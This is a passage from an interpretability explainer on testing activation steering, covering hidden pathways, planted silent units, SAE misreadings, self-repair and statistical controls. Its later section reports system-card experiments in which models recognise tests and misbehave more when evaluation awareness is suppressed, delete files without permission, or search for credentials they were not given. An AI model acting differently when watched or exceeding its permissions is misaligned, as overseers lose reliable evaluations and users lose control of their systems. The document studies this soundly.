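As a check, Grant and colleagues move the steered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. The effect disappears, which they take to confirm that it depended on the divergence. But that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and the network does not classify it as A either, so an average of natural activations may not behave like a natural activation. The second B example, which succeeded through an ordinary unit, would also fail this check.

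The other pernicious case is a dormant change, which affects the output only in contexts the researcher has not tested. Grant and colleagues add a class C to their network, along with a context value v that favours it. For the first steered B example, the network answers A as intended when v is below 0.75, but C when v is above that. Without steering, it answers C only when v exceeds 1.25. If all the test prompts have a low v, steering appears to have no side effects.

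### Training interventions to stay closer to normal

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS:

penalty = ½|h′ − h\*|² − ½cos(h′, h\*)

Here h′ is the altered activation, and h\* is the average of natural activations that already have the properties the intervention is meant to produce. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty instead of the model's answers cut the divergence along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% either way. Less divergent interventions also transferred better to classes not used in training.

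The penalty reduces all divergence, including harmless divergence. Grant and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee the removal of hidden pathways. The method also requires natural examples of the intended result and a trainable direction. An SAE feature's decoder direction is fixed, so the method can't be applied directly to feature steering.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers were already arguing about hidden pathways in 2023, in connection with activation patching. This technique runs a model on one prompt while copying in part of its activation from another. Patching along a single direction v of length one copies only the coordinate along v:

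h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a three-unit network to show that patching can produce the right output through a unit the network does not normally use. On input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, which equals x. Unit 1 is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 is dormant: it could affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. The table shows the result of patching from input 5 into input 1.

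| Direction patched | Units after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone does not work, but patching the direction halfway between them works as well as patching unit 3. Unit 1 supplies the difference between the two inputs, and unit 2 carries that difference to the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Steering is even more prone to this problem because it does not need a difference between inputs. Adding 2 to unit 2, the dormant unit, would also change the output from 1 to 5.

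They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one name. In one, Mary and John visit a store and John hands some milk to someone, so the model should answer "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction among one layer's feed-forward units that carried information about the order of the names. Patching along it removed an average of 46.7% of the logit gap between the right and wrong names. Patching all of the layer's units widened the gap by 8%, which is odd if one direction among them carries the information. When the researchers kept only the part of the direction that can change the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. In the corresponding test for a direction in the full activation after the same layer, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

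Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations often vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine direction may also have a component in those ignored directions. In the three-unit network, they remove that component from unit 3, which everyone accepts as a genuine direction. Patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject unit 3.

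This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector short. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, and say that this would make the apparent illusion larger. In fact, rescaling restores the full output of 5, but it does the same for the illusory direction, so the rescaled test can't distinguish the two in this network. The network has only one output, so its output weights respond to only one direction. GPT-2's layer has 768 outputs, so the test can be informative there.

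Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are more persuasive. Patching along the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything, though the logit gap can shrink by half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often do the same job, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this may only train the direction to produce one particular answer.

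Much of the disagreement is about what the experiment is supposed to explain. Both sides accept that patching can use a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues regard such a pathway as an interesting fact about the network. That view is reasonable for claims about what an intervention can do, but it does not support the claim that the model uses the pathway on ordinary text.

### Planting hidden pathways to test detectors

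In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions depend on hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, get around this by planting such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit works like the toy unit above:

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. They set the threshold b slightly above the highest value that u·x reaches on any benchmark prompt, so the unit stays silent on all of them. Some planted units affect the output directly, while others drive one, 64 or 128 existing neurons. In the version with 128, the researchers keep every neuron within its usual range, so that only the combination is unusual.

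They ran 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between singular and plural verbs and between "he" and "she". To test whether a success was genuine, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer changed back, they counted the success as a wrong-mechanism success.

An altered activation far from any natural one would be the obvious warning sign. Liu and Chen compared this sign with a test further downstream they call hidden-pathway contribution. The test first records each later neuron's range on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. It then repeats the intervention while holding each of those neurons within its range, and measures how much of the gap between the two answers disappears. In the toy example, the unit's usual range contains only 0, so the whole bridge effect would disappear.

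Each score below is the chance that a test rates a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover all models and tasks.

| Test | Some neurons outside their usual range | All neurons within their usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding later neurons within their usual range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
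| The same, after projecting onto similar natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing at identifying genuine steering successes, because successes that worked through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small push change the answer, while the model's own mechanism needs a larger one. The result may partly reflect how strong they made the planted units, but it shows that a small distance does not guarantee a genuine effect.

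The downstream test did much better, partly because, for pathways made of new silent units, it switches off nearly the same units that define the right answer. Liu and Chen treat this case only as a sanity check. Projection helped on most models in the hard case, where the pathway keeps every neuron within its usual range, but no test was reliable for Qwen on the pronoun task.

Searching for an effective direction made the problem worse. When the researchers trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. They also trained directions on the unmodified models and applied them at up to four times the natural difference, and 31–77% of those successes still came mainly from planted pathways. This second test resembles steering, where researchers find a direction on normal activations and then push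 much further along it. For newly trained directions in GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successes due mainly to planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. It also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%.

Planted pathways don't show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. When the intervention added an average difference at strengths up to 5, the figure was at most 0.2%. These low rates are reassuring about ordinary steering vectors on simple two-way choices. But the check detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range. Liu and Chen also did not steer SAE features or study open-ended text.

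In Qwen, DAS still found directions that changed the verb after it was barred from using the single most variable direction in the activations and the direction it had found before. Of 154 such successes, 49 were suspicious because they depended on neurons with activations outside their usual range. Without planted pathways, nobody can confirm that those 49 used the wrong mechanism.

### Why SAEs misread steering vectors

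Unusual vectors can also mislead the tools that researchers use to interpret them. Some early work tried to explain steering vectors by passing them through an SAE and reading off the active features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why this goes wrong, using a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B. They compared its features with those of a vector made entirely of zeros:

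| Feature | Value for the steering vector | Value for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Any values an SAE produces from a vector of zeros come from its fixed offsets, because the input contains no information. Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so the offsets affect the SAE's output much more than the vectors do. Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem, because natural activations also have components that are present whatever the text. The SAE's offsets cancel these components, but a steering vector made by subtracting one prompt's activation from another lacks them.

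A separate problem is that an SAE can't assign negative values to features. Among the features active on either kind of training prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the target behaviour. The steering vector should suppress these features, but the SAE gives them a value of 0. It may also give a positive value to an unrelated feature. For example, feature 14004 was active on the prompts without that behaviour, and its direction is nearly opposite to that of feature 3517 (cosine −0.82). Moving away from 14004 therefore looked like moving towards 3517, although 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

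Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on each prompt's activation and then subtracting the feature values. This keeps the SAE's inputs normal and allows negative differences, but it combines the errors of two approximations. They leave this idea for later work.

### Later layers that offset an intervention

An unnatural activation can produce an effect that would not otherwise appear. Later layers can also hide an effect that matters in ordinary use. When researchers deleted attention heads or whole layers, they found that later components made up for part of the loss. They called this self-repair.

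Ahmad and colleagues attribute much of this compensation to components that already opposed the signal before it was deleted. In Gemma-2-9B, one such component lowered the logit margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 when the signal was intact and raised it by 3.9 when the researchers strongly reversed the signal. The final normalisation, which rescales whatever an ablation leaves behind, could also contribute, but it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

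*Conditional Co-Ablation* instead describes backups as dormant, and finds them by measuring how much the effect of ablating a component grows after the main components are ablated. The two accounts may describe the same components. In Ahmad and colleagues' formula, E(λ) = a + γλ, a component with a = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 in the intact model (λ = 1) and 2 when ablation removes the signal (λ = 0). The component looks dormant in the intact model, although it responds to the signal in the same way before and after ablation.

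The same opposition could make amplifying the signal less effective. If the formula held beyond the natural range, doubling the signal to λ = 2 would make this component oppose it by 2. Ahmad and colleagues only weakened or reversed the signal, so they did not test this. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct each other several times on nearly every token during ordinary processing, so offsetting is not just a response to damage.

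Small pushes can have no effect even when nothing corrects them. In the example at the start of this section, a push of 2 leaves the unit below its threshold, and a later step that depends only on a coordinate's sign does not change if the push is too small to reverse that sign. A weak steering test can therefore find no effect along a direction that matters on other prompts.

### Models that recover in mid-answer

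A model can also resist steering in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them with irrelevant SAE features. They set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. They then used Claude 4.5 Haiku as a judge to find answers in which the steered model stopped and started again.

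In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and, with the steering still on, gave a mostly relevant explanation. Its score rose from 0 on the first attempt to 75 on the second.

Such recoveries were uncommon. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in 3.8%. Four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in less than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it may have missed answers that drifted back to the topic without one. McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which contrastive activation addition was less effective in larger models.

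The model can restart without detecting the steering. It can apparently notice the problem just by reading what it has written, and steering makes recovery harder. When the researchers gave the off-topic text to an unsteered copy of the model as the start of its own answer, the copy corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. About 95% of the copy's corrections improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's.

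It is less clear why the model stays on topic afterwards. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 without earlier text, 30.4 after a relevant passage of matching length, and 54.5 after a real correction. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent relevant text explains only about half of the recovery. But they took the real corrections from answers that had already improved, while the other continuations were new attempts, so some of the remaining difference could come from selecting successes.

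They also identified 26 features linked to self-correction. When they set these to zero, the share of answers that recovered fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features that were similarly active did not lower it. However, for Llama-3.3-70B they steered at layer 33, where the results were better, using features from an SAE trained on layer 50. The features' labels may not fit what those directions do at the earlier layer.

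The result of testing a steering-based explanation depends on the prompt and on which part of the answer the judge reads. A test that stops after 25 tokens might record a strong effect, while one that grades the end of a long answer might record almost none. Instructing the model to get back on track after drifting off topic raised the share of answers with restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%.

### Ablation compared with strong amplification

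Ablating an SAE feature usually disturbs the activation less than amplifying it does, because the feature is already zero on most tokens and the change can't be larger than the feature's current contribution. A clear effect from ablation that matched controls don't produce is good evidence that the model relies on the feature on those prompts. In the example at the start of this section, ablation would correctly show that the bridge direction does nothing in ordinary use, since moving x from 1 to 0 leaves the unit inactive.

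Ablation can create unnatural states. Removing a feature for France while features for Paris and the French language stay active may leave a combination that no text produces. Zero may also be an unusual value for a neuron. Ahmad and colleagues found that setting their main neurons to zero pushed some prompts' signals far outside the natural range.

If ablating a feature has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because later components may have compensated for the loss or another feature may carry the same information. Strong amplification may reveal an influence that ablation missed, but it shows how later layers respond to the direction, and some of those responses may never occur on ordinary text.

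A researcher can raise a feature to values that it reaches naturally on other texts. If a feature ranges from 0 to 8, an effect at 8 is better evidence about its ordinary use than an effect that first appears at 80. The combination of the raised feature and the rest of the activation may still be unusual, because the two come from different texts.

Steering with Qwen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature produced the contemplative voice at a strength of +500, which adds a vector about a third as long as the average activation at that layer. This shows that the direction can produce the voice, but only tests within the feature's natural range could show whether the feature contributes to it in unsteered answers.

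## What a steering test can verify, and how to run one

When amplifying a feature produces the output its label predicts, a researcher may conclude that the model represents the labelled concept along that direction. Three weaker claims would also fit the result, and each of the four needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect: pushing along this direction changes the output | Steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts differ by more than repeated sampling can explain | No difference at any strength, in a test that can detect a known effect |
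| Label: the change fits the label over a stated range of prompts and strengths | The label correctly predicts outputs on new prompts where rival labels predict something else, and matched random directions do less | A rival label predicts better, or random directions do as much |
| Use: the feature does this in unsteered runs | Ablating the feature at its natural values changes the behaviour more than ablating similarly active features | The feature is inactive when the behaviour occurs, or matters only at values it never reaches |
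| Representation: this direction is the model's representation of the concept | The effect carries over to new kinds of text, and rival directions fail where this one works | A clearly different direction does the same job equally well |

If ablation changes nothing, the model may still use the feature, since later components can compensate for its loss.

### Estimands and identifiability

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability claims often outrun their evidence because researchers don't specify the quantity they want to know. They call this quantity the estimand. If s(h) is a score for the output the model produces from activation h, amplifying and ablating a feature have different estimands:

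effect of amplifying = average of [ s(h + αd) − s(h) ]

effect of ablating = average of [ s(h) − s(h − zd) ]

Researchers can measure the effect of amplifying a feature precisely and still learn little about the effect of ablating it. When steering works only through pernicious divergence, amplifying the feature can have a large effect while ablating it has none.

A test of the right estimand can still leave several explanations open. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the evidence doesn't distinguish. A quantity is identifiable up to such a class if the evidence determines the class but not which member is true. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, "coffee" and "the letters coff" explained the same steering results until the funeral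 prompt distinguished them.

Joshi and colleagues also sort questions by the evidence they need, using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is refusal:

- Association: do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? If so, researchers can decode refusal from that layer.
- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If so, the change works under the tested conditions. It may not work on new jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training), and other parts of the model may also control refusal.
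- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt where the model complied with a harmful request, what change to the activations would have made it refuse?

A label's accuracy on new texts is evidence that the feature is associated with the labeled concept, while a steering result is evidence about the effect of intervening on the feature. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without further assumptions. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt and random seed with a feature removed, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. The rerun still doesn't show which concept the feature stands for.

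In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This figure depends on how they ranked verbs. For example, they counted "encodes" as potentially counterfactual, which many researchers may not intend.

### Steering as a causal check or as a control handle

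Steering at least shows what a direction does, whereas labels based on activating texts are less reliable evidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that such labels rest on correlations, and that even arbitrarily chosen directions often receive plausible ones. It cites a study of BERT, an older language model, in which people gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the example texts came from.

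Sharkey and colleagues treat every description of a component as a hypothesis, and criticize researchers for often presenting hypotheses as conclusions. They say a good description should let researchers predict what happens when they ablate or activate the component. They set a higher standard for methods, which should help with practical tasks that weren't chosen to favor them and be competitive with the alternatives.

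They also recommend checking a description with a different method from the one that produced it, and rejecting it if the second method gives a different description. This rule is too strict for SAE features, because a feature can have one correct description of its inputs and a different one of its effects. For example, one feature was active on "contact" and made the model write "lenses". The rule works better when both descriptions are of the feature's inputs or both are of its effects.

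On the opposing view, steering shows that a vector controls behaviour but doesn't establish what the vector means. Joshi and colleagues call a vector that reliably makes a model refuse a "control handle", but say it may mix several concepts, be one of many vectors with the same effect, or use a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. They would want to see the effect transfer to other kinds of text and combine as expected with other interventions before concluding that the model computes with this direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that steering can show that a direction is sufficient for a behaviour in some context while bypassing the steps that would normally activate the feature.

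According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others consider practical success enough and would judge interpretability by results on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail in real use. They accept, however, that tasks differ in what they require. Steering may need only the subspace that contains a concept, whereas editing a fact may require its individual elements.

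Whether successful steering is enough evidence depends on the claim. It can show that changing a feature makes a model's answers more polite, but not why the model is polite. Steering is also better at ruling out labels than confirming them, because the result from one well-chosen prompt can contradict a label, while a successful test is consistent with every label that implies the same output.

### Choosing what to compare

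*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model's stories towards and away from social events at six strengths. It compared them with unsteered stories from the same random seeds and with stories steered in a random direction. Steering in the random direction lowered the rate of social events by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 and 7.8 points at strength 32. At those strengths, the rate was 23.7 and 33.9 points higher with steering towards social events than with steering in the random direction.

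At strength 4, the 95% intervals for the effects in both directions excluded zero, but neither effect remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without such a correction, a researcher who tries enough settings will eventually find a significant effect by chance.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) separately tested several claims that researchers often combine as "steering worked". Their main example was a steering vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, built by contrastive activation addition. They compared it with 960 other directions, and set each direction's strength so that it changed predictions on unrelated prompts by a KL divergence of about 0.1. They did not use the sycophancy scores to set the strengths, so this step could not favour any direction.

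Random directions had 26.5% of the vector's effect on average. A random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so this much of the effect seems to come from disturbing the model in any direction. None of the 320 random directions had as large an effect as the vector, which is good evidence that its direction matters. Reversing the vector also nearly reversed the effect, from 4.23 to −3.90.

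But directions did not have to be very similar to the vector to have most of its effect:

| Cosine with the steering vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.30 are about 73 degrees apart. Outperforming random directions is therefore evidence that a direction matters, but very little evidence that it is the model's representation of anything. The table pools three kinds of direction that also differ in other ways, and it covers only one behaviour, one layer and one model.

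*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a broader set of steering vectors. On new examples, the vectors had an average effect of 0.124 (95% interval 0.105–0.144). Controls matched for length, controls matched for their effect on unrelated prompts, and vectors built from shuffled labels all averaged near zero. The paper stresses that this result doesn't make any vector the unique representation of a behaviour.

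### Controls that resemble the vector

Shuffled labels are an attractive control because they keep the examples and the method the same. Luo and colleagues randomly reversed the two prompts in each training pair before averaging. In principle this removes the behaviour from the vector, but a quarter of the resulting vectors still had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. How far the cosines spread depends on

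A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

where dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i, u is the direction of the average difference, and rms is the root mean square. If every difference has length 2 and a component of 1 along u, A is 0.5 however many pairs there are, so collecting more data doesn't help. For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61, close to the measured spread of 0.58.

Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. An average near zero, like the one in *How Far Can You Steer?*, could hide such vectors, because shuffled vectors that point toward the original cancel out those that point away from it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the cosines along with the results.

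A steering vector also depends on the examples used for contrast. One way to build a vector for a word is to take the activation on a prompt about that word and subtract the average activation over prompts about other words. If changing the other words changes what steering does, part of the effect comes from them rather than the labeled word. If it doesn't, the different vectors are equivalent in their steering effects.

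### Testing rival labels and judges

If a vector makes a model disagree with mistaken users, that doesn't show it makes the model less sycophantic, because a vector that made the model contradict everyone would have the same effect. To distinguish these explanations, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in two ways each. Steering improved the scores in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered them in three when the user was right. This pattern fits a general tendency to contradict users better than it fits reduced sycophancy.

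Human ratings of free text gave a different result from the automatic scores. Steering made DeepSeek give the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, with no loss for users who were right. Qwen, which had the only favourable result on the automatic scores, improved by less than two points. An automatic judge was not reliable enough to settle the question, since its agreement with the human ratings was only 0.56, and Luo and colleagues had required 0.80 on the same scale. An explanation based on a judge's ratings depends on the judge's accuracy, so researchers should check the judge on a sample before using its ratings.

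A failed test means little unless a positive control shows that the test can succeed. Luo and colleagues ran their test on a vector for continuing English text in French, which passed in both models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) builds a positive control differently. It deletes the only emotional word from a sentence, so the cause of the change in sentiment is known, and checks whether feature ablations detect that cause.

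The number of controls also limits what a test can show. A feature that beats all B random directions gets a p-value of 1/(B + 1), the smallest possible. Luo and colleagues first tried 100 directions of each of three kinds. After correction for three comparisons, the lowest p-value they could get was 3/101, or about 0.03, so the vector could not have met their threshold of 0.01. They then raised the number to 320 of each kind.

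### How developers use steering as a check

Anthropic first steered features to check their labels. In its later system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, it uses steering to test whether a model's internal representations affect its behavior. These experiments are relevant here because they involve production models, which are probably far larger than most models in the research above.

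Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) covers evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a situation is a test. On 100 invented scenarios that offered a chance to misbehave, the model's responses mentioned a suspected test more than 80% of the time, and the model never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed features and steering vectors related to evaluation awareness. Each suppression reduced how often the model mentioned testing, and some raised the rate of misbehaviour, to at most 8–9%.

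As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE feature vectors of the same length as the vectors being tested. The random vectors reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the largest effects were not due only to disturbing the model's activations. The evidence is weaker for vectors that raised misbehaviour to only 1%, since one case in 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2–5.4%. With only ten controls, the p-value can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, even for a vector with a larger effect than all of them.

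Anthropic also describes the effect as "highly dataset-dependent". Misbehaviour rose to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic considers whether steering might instead have damaged the model's reasoning, or whether the vectors might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. It thinks the second explanation is less likely, partly because the texts that activate the features don't suggest ethics. That reason is weak, because steering is supposed to provide evidence that activating texts can't.

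Anthropic also looked for evidence that the features matter without steering. It sampled 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model and found that the features' unsteered activations predicted which answers showed misbehavior, but explained only a small part of the variation. The evidence that the model ordinarily uses these features is therefore much weaker than the evidence that steering them changes its behavior.

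The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) uses a control closer to the vectors under test. Anthropic built control vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. It limited steering to about the highest strength at which broken output stayed negligible. Steering to suppress evaluation awareness moderately increased misbehaviour in simulated conversations, while the neutral vectors had smaller effects or no significant ones.

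Another experiment in the card combined steering with unsteered data. Amplifying vectors for positive emotions, such as "peaceful", made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions while coding, such as deleting files without permission. In unsteered transcripts, the same vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones. This agreement makes it more plausible that the model's ordinary behaviour depends on these vectors, but doesn't prove it, because something else in the transcripts could cause both the activation and the action.

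The same card describes a feature whose label would mislead anyone who tested only one sign. In a task where the model had searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have, Anthropic steered a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, as the label suggests, but so did moderate amplification, at strengths well below those that damage the output. A judge who counted only searches would have recorded the same effect for both signs, even though the model behaved differently. It did the task by ordinary means and never considered the search when the feature was suppressed, but often called the task unsafe and refused when it was amplified. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of a risky action and disapproval of it.

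The section on model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on a network that translates activations into sentences, and reports no steering experiments. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post about the next version, cheema argues for intervening. According to the post, a judge model concluded that evaluation awareness shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but that model's system card gives little or no estimate of how behaviour would differ without it. The criticism is fair, because a readout can show that a model treats a situation as a test, but estimating the effect on behaviour requires changing that state or the situation.

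### A worked test with invented numbers

This example and its numbers are invented. An explainer model has labelled an SAE feature "formal tone" based on solicitors' letters and official notices. The feature's natural values run from 0 to 8. A researcher amplifies it at strength 20 on ten prompts and gets nine formal answers, compared with three without steering.

In a proper test, the researcher fixes the prompts, steering strengths, judge and pass marks before running it. The judge doesn't know which answers come from the steered model, and its ratings agree well with human ratings on a sample. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

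| Check | Invented result | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|---|
| First try, strength 20 | 9 of 10 answers formal, compared with 3 of 10 | The feature makes the model formal |
| 200 new prompts, strength 20 | Of 160 practical requests, 85% (79–90%) get formal answers, compared with 35% (28–43%). For fiction, 5 of 40, compared with 4 | It makes practical answers formal, but apparently not fiction |
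| Coherence | 45% of practical answers are intact at strength 20, 95% at strength 8 and 98% without steering | Strength 20 mostly breaks the text, so only the weaker pushes count |
| Two-sided sweep on practical requests | 20% (15–27%) formal at −8, 60% (52–67%) at +8 | Formality rises and falls with strength while the text is intact |
| 99 random directions | None reaches 60% at size 8; 12 reach 85% at size 20 | The effect at +8 depends on the direction |
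| Rival label: "legal documents" | On 80 requests for formal but non-legal text, legal wording appears in 55% (44–65%) of answers at +8, compared with 2.5% (1–9%) | It makes answers read like legal documents |
| Ablation on 200 prompts where the feature is active | Legal wording falls from 60% (53–67%) to 40% (33–47%); formal answers fall from 90% to 89% | The model uses it for legal wording on these prompts |
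| Similar feature from another SAE, cosine 0.5 | Legal wording in 42 of 80 answers, compared with 44 of 80 for the original | It is one of at least two directions with this effect |

The random directions change the conclusion about strength 20, even though the feature's most impressive result in the table is at that strength. If disturbed models tend to fall back on stiff prose, a large push in many directions will make answers more formal. At strength 20, 12 of the 99 random directions do as well as the feature, which gives a p-value of 13/100. At strength 8, none does, so the p-value is 1/100. This check needs the most computation because it takes 15,840 answers at each strength.

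The feature is off on most practical requests, so getting informal answers to them at −8 shows only that the direction can influence formality both ways, not that the feature normally makes these answers formal.

The most important check compares the original label, "formal tone", with a rival, "legal documents". Legal writing is formal, so both labels predict the results of every earlier check. To separate them, the researcher steers the model on requests for formal writing about non-legal topics, such as a formal explanation of how to poach an egg. The unsteered answers are already formal, so "formal tone" predicts little change, while "legal documents" predicts added legal clauses and words such as "hereinafter". The original label was too broad to predict what steering would add, although it was not false.

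Ablation then tests the feature's role in ordinary use. The 200 prompts ask for letters to landlords and employers, where the feature is naturally active. Removing it lowers legal wording to 40%, while removing similarly active features leaves legal wording at 58% on average, so the drop is not just the result of removing something. Formality hardly changes. This shows that the letters stay formal without the feature, but not that the feature plays no part in making them formal, since other features may also support formality.

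Given the feature from another SAE, the researcher can't call the original direction the model's only representation of legal style. The two may share a component that causes the legal style, which the researcher could test by steering with the shared and unshared parts separately. Until then, the researcher could defend this description: "In this layer, adding up to 8 times this direction makes answers to practical requests read more like legal documents, and the model relies partly on the feature for legal wording in formal letters."
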